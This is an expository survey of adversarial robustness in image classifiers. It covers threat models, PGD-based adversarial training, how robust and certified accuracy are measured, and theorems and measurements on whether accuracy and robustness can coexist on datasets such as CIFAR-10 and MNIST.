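# Adversarial robustness in theory and in practice: guarantees, architecture, loss and training

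## Adversarial examples, robustness measures and the gap in question

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label, such as "dog" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled pictures sets the adjustable numbers in this arithmetic, called parameters. These networks can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still fail on pictures that look the same as those to a person.

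An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right answer under such changes. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, traces the subject to two independent discoveries. One appeared in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a change too small to see could make a good network return a different label, and called the altered pictures adversarial examples. The other came from security research, where Battista Biggio's group evaded support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) and neural networks.

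Attackers search for adversarial examples directly, but ordinary testing misses them because they hardly ever arise by chance. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculated that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure.

### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which specifies what the model is robust to. Carlini and colleagues ask that a threat model cover the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may aim for any wrong label or for one particular label. For a malware detector, the only errors that matter are malicious files classified as harmless.

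For images, researchers usually define the attacker's capability with a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a limit ε on that size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, and the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance. Most work on robust image classifiers uses ℓ∞, and the usual ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is ε = 8/255. Digital pictures store each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with ε = 8/255 can therefore change all the values at once, moving each one up or down independently by as much as 8 steps, or about 3% of the scale. For example, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

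The limit has to be small enough that the correct label stays correct. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker allowed anything over 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could have achieved that accuracy. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, researchers use limits as large as 0.3, because the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them.

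A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and see its outputs. Robustness research mostly assumes a white-box attacker, following the rule from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

The norm-based threat model doesn't cover everything a real attacker might try. Rotating a picture slightly, for instance, changes many pixel values by more than ε. Carlini and colleagues call this threat model "highly limited" but defend it, arguing that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too.

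### A linear classifier

The simplest classifier shows how changes this small add up. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and chooses between two labels by the sign of the total:

$$\text{score}(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

If the attacker adds δᵢ to each input, the score moves by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. No δᵢ may exceed ε in size, so each product contributes at most ε|wᵢ|. It contributes exactly that much when the attacker raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative ones (or the reverse, to push the score down). The worst ℓ∞ change, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Lecture 11*, also derive it, moves the score by

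$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|)$$

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072. Suppose every weight has size 0.01. The absolute weights then sum to 30.72, and an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can shift the score by about 0.96. Each value contributes only 0.0003 of this. If ordinary pictures score around 0.5 above or below zero, the attacker can flip the sign of practically all of them. Moving every value by the full 8/255, but up or down at random, would typically shift the score by only about 0.017, because most of the contributions cancel.

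In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) based their explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. As the number of inputs grows, so does the possible damage, even though the limit ε stays the same. Their linear classifier for telling 3s from 7s made errors on 1.6% of clean digits and on 99% after the worst change allowed at ε = 0.25. They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, since designers make them close to linear so that they are easy to train. That remains a hypothesis for deep networks, though the attack they derived from it works well.

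The linear case also has an exact guarantee. A picture with a score of 0.5 keeps its label as long as ε is below 0.5/30.72, or about 0.016, which is a little over 4 steps out of 255. Deep networks have no formula this simple, so one has to search for a harmful change or prove that none exists.

### Adversarial training and the attack inside it

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. The loss L is a number that is high when the model gives the right label a low probability. Adversarial training does the same with inputs that an attacker has already perturbed, and Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

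$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

For a picture x with label y, the inner maximization finds the allowed change δ that raises the loss most, which is the attack. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters to make the average of those worst losses small.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. One step is

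$$x^{t+1} = \text{clip}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)),\; x-\varepsilon,\; x+\varepsilon\big)$$

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" trains on CIFAR-10 with seven PGD steps, a step size α of 2 and a limit ε of 8, on the 0–255 scale. A colour value that was 120 in the original picture must therefore stay between 112 and 128. Suppose a random start moves it to 127. PGD calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each value to raise the loss. If that direction is up for this value, PGD adds 2, which makes 129, and then clips it to 128. Other values may go down by 2 in the same step. The network then processes the changed picture, and PGD calculates a new gradient for the next step. After seven steps, training uses the result in place of the original.

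An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of full size ε. This step is the worst possible change for a linear classifier, but the attack is much weaker where the loss is curved.

PGD may miss the allowed change that causes the highest loss, so adversarial training minimizes a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, contrast this with certified training, which in its basic form minimizes an upper bound, obtained by overestimating the range of outputs that the allowed changes can cause. The true value lies between the two bounds, both during training and when researchers evaluate a trained network.

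### Measuring from above and from below

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. Certified accuracy is the share for which someone has proved this.

Measuring clean accuracy takes one pass over the test set. Robust accuracy is far harder to measure because it depends on every allowed change to each picture, and the number of possible changes is astronomical. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all cases in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Researchers instead attack the model and count the inputs it still classifies correctly. This gives an upper estimate of robust accuracy, because the count may include inputs on which a stronger attack would have succeeded.

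The choice of attack can greatly affect a network's measured robustness. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing it only with FGSM would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

Extra PGD steps do not always help. When a network assigns nearly all its probability to one label, the gradient of the usual loss can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model. A refined version of PGD using the usual loss left the model's accuracy at 79.67%, and adding three other attacks lowered it to 40.22%. Dividing the model's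 scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made ordinary PGD work much better.

Certified accuracy, by contrast, can underestimate robust accuracy, because it counts an input only when a proof succeeds, and a proof may fail on an input that is safe. Suppose an attack leaves 45 of 100 test pictures correctly classified, and a proof succeeds for 20 of those. Robust accuracy then lies between 20% and 45%, and the other 25 pictures are unresolved. The interval can be narrow. For one MNIST network trained with proofs in mind, Croce and Hein report 93.32% proved and 93.96% under attack. The interval is usually much wider for networks trained without regard to certification.

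A low certified accuracy is thus weak evidence that a network is easy to fool. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network can be hard to fool even when there is no practical way to prove it, while a linear classifier has an exact guarantee that may cover only tiny changes to the input. They also note that a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Certified accuracy counts only inputs whose predictions are both correct and certified as stable.

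Some standard tools are used to measure robustness. AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, is a fixed set of four attacks that counts the model as failing on an input if any of them succeeds. RobustBench, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in a 2021 paper of the same name, is a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack under common threat models. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no allowed change to a given input alters a network's prediction.

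### Three separate gaps

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart, and found that standard image datasets meet this condition except for a handful of bad examples. On CIFAR-10, however, their ordinarily trained network had 93.81% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack. Their most robust network reached 52.32% under the same attack, with 84.69% clean accuracy. The gap is between the robust classifier that exists and the one that training finds. Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that a large enough network can represent almost any function, but that this does not mean a training algorithm will find the right one.

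Certificates also have a gap between the mathematical function and the program that runs. The proof usually concerns a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds its results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different score. This is usually harmless, but a guarantee is supposed to hold even at the edge of its range, where a slight difference can change the label. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) accordingly describes certified guarantees as holding under the assumptions of the certification method. *Position* (2025), a paper on what certified robustness contributes to security, takes the view that certified robustness still needs much more development before widespread use in real systems.

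The claimed cause of an improvement can also differ from its actual cause. Suppose a team proposes a new loss function and reports 58% robust accuracy, against 53% for the old loss in an earlier paper, but the team also used a wider network and extra training images. Either of these could account for some or all of the five points. They are confounders, meaning differences between two compared methods other than the feature that gets the credit. To control for them, the team can train the same wide network with the old loss and the same extra images. If this reaches 57%, the new loss accounts for only one point, and even that could be luck unless it persists when both methods are run again from different random starting values.

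Extra data is a confounder in practice as well, and Croce and colleagues mark the leaderboard entries that use it because it clearly improves both clean and robust accuracy. In an early example of confounding, Goodfellow and colleagues reported that the clean error rate of an MNIST network fell from 0.94% to an average of 0.78% after adversarial training, but they had also enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and changed the rule for when to stop training. The larger network had an error rate of 1.14% without adversarial training, so size alone cannot explain the gain. The effect of the stopping rule is harder to determine. Of their five final runs, which differed only in their random seeds, four had an error rate of 0.77% and one had 0.83%.

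Yang and colleagues ended their 2020 paper by calling for work on both theory and practice to close the gap between them. They also urged further study of the parts of deep learning, such as architecture, loss function and training method, that "may compound the perceived gains in robustness and accuracy".

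## Theorems on whether accuracy and robustness can coexist

Networks trained to resist attacks usually do worse on clean images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), ordinary training reached 92.20% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training at ε = 8/255 lowered this to 79.57% but raised robust accuracy under PGD from zero to 41.93%. The training method may be causing the drop, or there may be no classifier that does well on both measures, in which case better training won't help.

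Theorists have studied the second possibility by asking what the best possible classifier could achieve, leaving aside how to find it. Several theorems from 2018 suggest that accuracy and robustness conflict, while a 2020 theorem by Yang and colleagues suggests that they can coexist. The proofs don't contradict each other because they concern different kinds of data, and the dispute is over which kind real images are.

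### A problem with a built-in conflict

Tsipras and colleagues invented a classification problem simple enough to analyse completely. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has d + 1 features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

The first feature equals the label with probability p, say 95%. The others are normally distributed with variance 1 and a tiny mean η. With d = 10,000 of these weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of a single one matches the label only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that predicts the label from the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time.

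Now let an ℓ∞ attacker change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. When the label is +1, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature, which moves its mean from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features then look exactly as they would for the label −1, so the averaging classifier is almost always wrong. A change of 0.06 cannot turn the first feature from +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

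Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer classifier escapes the choice. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For the proof, let A be the probability that a classifier goes against the weak features when the first feature agrees with them, and B the same probability when the first feature disagrees with them. On clean data the weak features point to the right label, so going against them is an error, and the error rate is pA + (1 − p)B. Under attack they point to the wrong label, so the classifier is right only when it goes against them. The first feature now disagrees with them with probability p, so the accuracy is (1 − p)A + pB. Since p is at least one half, each term is at most p/(1 − p) times the matching term in the clean error rate, so the accuracy under attack is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error rate.

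With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is 95%, and the classifier that uses only the first feature reaches it. Even unlimited training data would not raise these bounds, because they follow from the data distribution.

The same paper shows that in this setting, with η at least 4/√d, ordinary training of a support vector machine gives over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training makes both clean and robust accuracy equal to p.

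### Errors that are never far away

Other theorists looked for a conflict between accuracy and robustness that would hold for many distributions. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, and call the set of those inputs E. An attacker succeeds on every input within distance ε of E. In high dimensions, an effect called concentration of measure can make this neighbourhood cover nearly all inputs.

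For data from a standard Gaussian distribution and ℓ2 changes, the exact statement is an old result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality:

$$\mu(E_\varepsilon) \;\ge\; \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu(E)) + \varepsilon\big)$$

Here μ(E) is the probability that an example falls in the error set E, E_ε is the set of points within distance ε of E, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ(E) is 1%, then Φ⁻¹(μ(E)) is −2.33. Adding ε = 4.65 raises this to about 2.33, which corresponds to a probability of 99%. In 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, a typical Gaussian example has length 28. A change one sixth as long is enough to move 99% of examples into the error set, whatever its shape.

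The theorems differ in what they require of the data:

- Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, took points spread evenly over high-dimensional spheres. They proved that the error rate alone limits the average distance to the nearest error, whatever the model. When they trained three networks on such data, the errors lay about as far away as the theorem permits. Dohmatob (2018), in *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness*, extended the bound to a wider family of distributions.
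- Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, took images from a smooth generative model, a function that turns random Gaussian vectors into pictures. Smoothness means that a small move among the vectors makes a small change in the picture.
- Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, required only that each class have a bounded probability density, on a sphere or in the cube of all possible images.
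- Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody covered every concentrated distribution. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, restate their theorem: the risk under attack is at least the size of the smallest neighbourhood that any set as large as the error set can have.

The version of Shafahi and colleagues looks the most applicable to images, so it deserves a check with numbers. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. The other half or more has a neighbourhood that covers almost the whole cube, leaving little volume for safe points. If the class has density at most U, little volume also means few examples. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes alike, a random example of the class is misclassified or open to attack with probability at least

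$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

At the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the fraction is about 5. U is at least 1, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for ℓ∞.

For an ℓ2 change of length 10, the bound holds until U reaches roughly 10²⁷⁵. CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 values, so if a class filled a region in which each value could vary over only half its range, its density would be 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, far above that limit. Real photographs are surely more restricted than that. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the data distribution, more than the number of dimensions, is the main cause of vulnerability.

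### Classes with a gap between them

Yang and colleagues studied r-separated distributions, in which any two examples from different classes lie at least 2r apart. For such data, they constructed a classifier that labels every example correctly, even after any change of size up to r.

Let X⁽ⁱ⁾ be the set of all possible examples of class i. The classifier computes one number per class,

$$f_i(x) = \frac{\text{dist}(x, X^{(i)})}{r}$$

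and chooses the class with the smallest. The proof has three steps:

1. Moving x by some distance changes its distance to any set by no more than that, by the triangle inequality. A move of at most r therefore changes each fᵢ by at most 1. In other words, f has a local Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r.
2. An example of class y is at distance zero from its own class, so f_y is 0. It lies at least 2r from every other class, so every other fᵢ is at least 2.
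3. After a change of size up to r, f_y is at most 1 and the others are at least 1. Class y still has the smallest number. (A tie is possible only at exactly r.)

To see whether real data have such a gap, Yang and colleagues computed the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. This distance has to exceed 2ε. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (animal photographs sorted into nine broad classes).

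| Dataset | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test set to training set | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

The SVHN figure excludes three of 73,257 training examples, among them an image that appears twice, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5. Restricted ImageNet also needed cleaning, because three of its images are labelled both as a cat and as a dog. MNIST would pass even at the common limit of ε = 0.3.

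On CIFAR-10, the measured gap gives r = 0.106. An attack of size 0.031 then raises the number for the correct class from 0 to at most 0.29, while the numbers for the other classes stay at 1.71 or more, so the prediction remains correct by a comfortable margin.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary networks can represent such a function. They trained networks with access to the test set, which is normally invalid but is acceptable for an existence proof. The CIFAR-10 network reached 100.00% clean accuracy and 99.99% under attack, and the MNIST and SVHN networks reached at least 99.9% on both measures. Their networks trained without the test images fell far short of these results.

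### Checking the assumptions

Concentration and separation can hold for the same data. Gilmer and colleagues' problem has two classes, one on a sphere of radius 1.0 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 around the same centre. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) notes that the classes are perfectly separable. A classifier that thresholds a point's distance from the centre at 1.15 makes no errors and tolerates any change smaller than 0.15. Gilmer and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to this classifier, since there is no error set for points to be near, but it does show that a small error rate on such data is not enough to guarantee robustness.

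A reasonable learning method can fail to reach zero error even here, where the robust classifier is a one-line rule. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) points out that a nearest-neighbour classifier fails on the outer sphere. In high dimensions, a random point on that sphere is typically about 1.84 from another random point on it, but only about 1.64 from a point on the inner sphere.

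Yang and colleagues point out that the distribution used by Tsipras and colleagues is not r-separated. Its first feature sometimes disagrees with the label, and its weak features are normally distributed, so any combination of their values can occur with either label. Yang and colleagues add that the bound requires ε ≥ 2η, while the attacks used on images are small compared with the gaps between classes. From this and their measurements, they conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

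The argument about the size of ε is weaker than it looks, because the averaging classifier already falls to 50% accuracy at ε = η, half the required size. More seriously, the separation test cannot distinguish this distribution, on which no classifier can be both accurate and robust, from a separated one. In a sample of 50,000 examples with d = 10,000, even the closest pair with opposite labels would be more than 4 apart in ℓ∞ distance, while the test requires only 2ε = 0.12. The distance is this large because the two examples differ at random in 10,000 features, and a large difference in any one of them is enough.

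A gap between classes in a finite sample shows that some classifier is accurate and robust on that sample, but not that one exists for new pictures of the same kind. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. They argue that any close pairs from different classes must be rare enough to be missing from the test sets. But under Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, close pairs are also missing from any sample of realistic size, and accuracy and robustness still conflict.

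An experiment in the appendix of Yang and colleagues' paper shows a related limit. They gave the images random labels and measured the gaps again. The smallest distance between training images with different labels was still more than 2ε on MNIST (0.231) and CIFAR-10 (0.125), but not on SVHN (0.012) or Restricted ImageNet (0.000). The theorem therefore guarantees that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for the randomly labeled CIFAR-10 training images, even though nobody could learn to predict such labels for new images.

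Yang and colleagues read the experiment as evidence that real classes are further apart than random ones. This holds for the closest pairs, but the average distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one with a different label was almost the same with the real labels (0.479) as with random ones (0.476). Most of that distance arises because any two photographs differ a good deal in at least one pixel value.

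### Measuring the limits on real images

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues tested whether image data are concentrated enough to explain the vulnerability of trained networks. They searched for a set that contains a given share of the images but has as small a neighbourhood as possible. Such a set could be the error set of some classifier, so finding one shows that concentration does not rule out a classifier with that error rate and that level of robustness.

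Their first method covered the dense clusters of images with boxes and used everything outside the boxes as the error set. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, they found an error set that contained 14.22% of the test images, and 29.21% of the test images lay within ε of it. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a similar clean error, 12.70%, but its error under attack was 52.96%. On MNIST, the error under attack was 8.28% for the error set and 10.70% for the network, which suggested that this network was near the limit of achievable robustness.

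*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) overturned that impression by searching among half-spaces, each consisting of all points on one side of a flat boundary. On Gaussian data the method gave 84.18%, very close to the known answer of 84.13%, and on images it found much better sets. For a clean error of about 5% on CIFAR-10, the lowest error under attack fell from 18.1% to 6.3%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, with a clean error of about 1%, it fell from 7.24% to 1.75%.

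Concentration therefore forces hardly any extra error on these datasets, so it can't be the main reason that trained networks are vulnerable. But this is only weak evidence that robust classifiers are achievable. A classifier built from such a set would have to label everything outside it correctly, and Prescott and colleagues say that this classifier may not be learnable. The search also ignores which class each picture belongs to. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) concludes that labels are essential for understanding the limits of robustness.

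A second way of measuring does use the labels. If a picture of class 3 and a picture of class 7 are at most 2ε apart, an attacker can turn both into the same picture, and any classifier will get at least one of them wrong. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turned this into an exact formula for two equally common classes:

$$\min_h\,(\text{error under attack}) = \tfrac12\,(1 - C)$$

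C is an optimal transport cost. It is the smallest share of pairs that an attacker cannot make identical, over all ways of matching the examples of one class with those of the other. Suppose each class has 2,000 pictures and the best matching contains 200 pairs that an attacker can make identical. Then C = 0.9, and every classifier has an error under attack of at least 5%, or 200 pictures out of 4,000. Unlike the bounds based on an error set, this one can be informative even when some classifier makes no errors on clean data.

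Bhagoji and colleagues applied the formula to classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the classes were too well separated for the bounds to be interesting. Under ℓ2 attacks, adversarially trained networks did worse than the bound, and the gap grew with the attacker's budget, most of all on CIFAR-10.

Yang and colleagues cite these bounds as further support, but on a finite dataset the bound is zero exactly when no two examples from opposite classes lie within 2ε of each other. It is the separation measurement in another form and has the same weakness. Pydi and Jog (2019) made similar calculations for classes 3 and 5 in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*. They warn that the true distribution may have a positive minimum error even where the sample has none. When they replaced the raw images with mixtures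 of Gaussians, the bounds rose as the Gaussians became wider.

In *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) later made the calculation practical for more than two classes by ignoring interactions among many classes at once, and tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Inferring a distribution's lowest possible error under attack from a sample remains difficult, because two almost identical distributions can differ in this error. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a three-class example in which the error is one third for every distribution in a sequence, but a different value for the distribution that the sequence approaches.

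### Classes that overlap

If real classes do overlap, some trade-off between accuracy and robustness may be unavoidable. Bhagoji and colleagues calculated its size for two Gaussian classes with the same covariance and opposite means. When all features have variance 1, an ℓ∞ attacker moves each feature's mean toward zero by up to ε, which erases any feature whose mean is within ε of zero. The most robust classifier ignores these features, even though they are useful on clean data.

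Suppose one feature has mean 2 and another 10,000 have mean 0.03, and let ε = 0.03. The classifier with the best clean accuracy uses all the features and errs on about 0.02% of clean examples and 14% of attacked ones. The most robust classifier uses only the large feature and errs on 2.3% of clean examples and 2.4% of attacked ones. Robustness lowers clean accuracy here, but much less than in the example of Tsipras and colleagues. In special cases it doesn't lower clean accuracy at all. For example, if the attacker's norm has the same shape as the spread of the data, one classifier is best for every ε.

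Two recent results extend the Gaussian analysis. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, outside one special case, adversarially trained linear transformers lose a fixed amount of clean accuracy even with unlimited data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that the accuracy lost to robustness vanishes as the number of dimensions grows if the classifier may fail on a small share of the allowed changes, but not if it must withstand all of them. The weaker requirement is useful against random disturbances, but an attacker will search for the changes on which the classifier fails.

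The most general recent theorem is more favourable to coexistence. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) compared the Bayes classifier, which has the best clean accuracy, with the classifier that has the best robust accuracy, without restricting the form of either. For two classes whose densities cross cleanly at the boundary, they proved that the two decision regions differ by a distance of at most Cε if the boundary is smooth, and C√ε if it has corners. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)). For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, that factor is 0.999, so the bound sets practically no limit.

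Morris and colleagues contrast their theorem with earlier conflicts between accuracy and robustness that they attribute to overly simple classifiers, and they describe the result of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers. But the proof by Tsipras and colleagues covers all classifiers, so greater flexibility does not remove that conflict. The two theorems are compatible because the newer one describes the limit as ε approaches zero for a fixed distribution, while the older one applies from ε = 2η. The distribution in the older theorem also lacks the density that the newer one requires, because its first feature takes only two values.

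The new bound may give little information at realistic sizes. For smooth boundaries, the constant C grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions and ε = 8/255 (for pixel values from 0 to 1), their product is already about 96, so the bound is informative only if the remaining factors are very small.

Morris and colleagues also proved a version for finite training sets, which requires up to 1/ε³ᵈ examples. Even their rough estimate of the minimum is above 1/εᵈ, since every region of size ε needs a training example. For data that filled all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, that would be more than 10⁴⁶⁰⁰ examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Photographs surely occupy a much smaller part of that space, but nobody knows how much smaller.

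## Why training can miss a robust classifier that exists

Separation and concentration theorems concern only whether a robust classifier exists. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) listed four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable. Perhaps no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation even with enough data, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Theorists have since closely studied one version of the last possibility, in which many classifiers fit the training data equally well and the algorithm returns a fragile one.

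### Too few examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues started from a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. Under attack, it classified almost all the training pictures correctly, but only 47% of the test pictures. Its accuracy on unattacked test pictures was about 87%, so most of the failure to generalize was specific to attacked pictures. On MNIST, the same method left only a small gap between training and test accuracy.

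To find out whether robustness needs more data in principle, they analysed two Gaussian classes with opposite means:

$$y = \pm 1 \text{ with equal probability}, \qquad x \sim \mathcal N(y\,\theta^*,\ \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta^*\|_2 = \sqrt d$$

The learner does not know θ\*, but it can take a single example (x, y), use w = yx as its weights, and classify a new input by the sign of the weighted sum. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this rule misclassifies at most 1% of clean inputs if σ is below a constant times d^(1/4).

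In an example with d = 3,072, as in a CIFAR-10 image, suppose every entry of θ\* is +1 or −1 and σ = 4.5. A classifier built from one training example has weights equal to the correct ±1 plus noise with standard deviation 4.5, so about 41% of the weights have the wrong sign. Clean accuracy is still about 99.6%, because the errors mostly cancel when the classifier adds up 3,072 products. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift that total by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, in which nothing cancels, so accuracy falls to about 58% at ε = 0.25. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights and brings robust accuracy above 99%.

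In general, a constant times ε²√d examples are enough for this averaging rule when ε is at most 1/4 and not extremely small. No learning algorithm can do much better, since with fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples the expected error under attack is almost one half. The requirement therefore grows roughly in proportion to √d, so a hundredfold increase in the number of features raises it about tenfold. The value of √d is a less reliable guide to how much more data robust learning needs. For d = 3,072, it suggests about 55 times as much if one ignores ε² and the constants, but the worked example needed only four times as much.

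The lower bound comes from the learner's uncertainty about θ\* after n examples. Given those examples, the learner's best description of a new input is a Gaussian around an estimated mean z for class +1 and around −z for class −1. When n is small, the evidence for each feature is weak and every entry of z is below ε in magnitude. The attacker can then subtract z from inputs of class +1 and add it to inputs of class −1, which makes the two classes look identical to anyone who has seen only those n examples. More computing power doesn't help the learner, although someone who knew θ\* could still classify robustly.

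Experiments on images agree qualitatively with this result. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and needed many more examples to reach a given accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

### The same task in different pixels

The need for extra data depends heavily on the form of the inputs. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class slightly more often than not. One example again suffices for clean accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more for robustness. A classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1, whichever is nearer, needs only one example to be robust, because rounding undoes every change smaller than 1.

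The nearly black-and-white digits of MNIST are close to this model. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer, robust training needed far fewer examples. The original network could have learned such a layer, so the change only restricted which classifiers the network could represent. On CIFAR-10, thresholding made no significant difference.

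Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, gave a more extreme theoretical example. Let inputs be uniform on the cube [0, 1]^d, and let the label depend on whether the first coordinate exceeds one half. The perfect classifier fails under attack on a share 2ε of inputs, or about 6% at ε = 8/255. Now rearrange the cube, without merging any points, so that the label depends on whether the average of all coordinates exceeds one half. A perfect classifier still exists, but it fails under attack on at least

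$$1 - \frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}$$

of inputs, which is about 92% for d = 3,072. The best possible clean accuracy survives any reversible transformation of the inputs, while the robustness of the classifier that achieves it does not.

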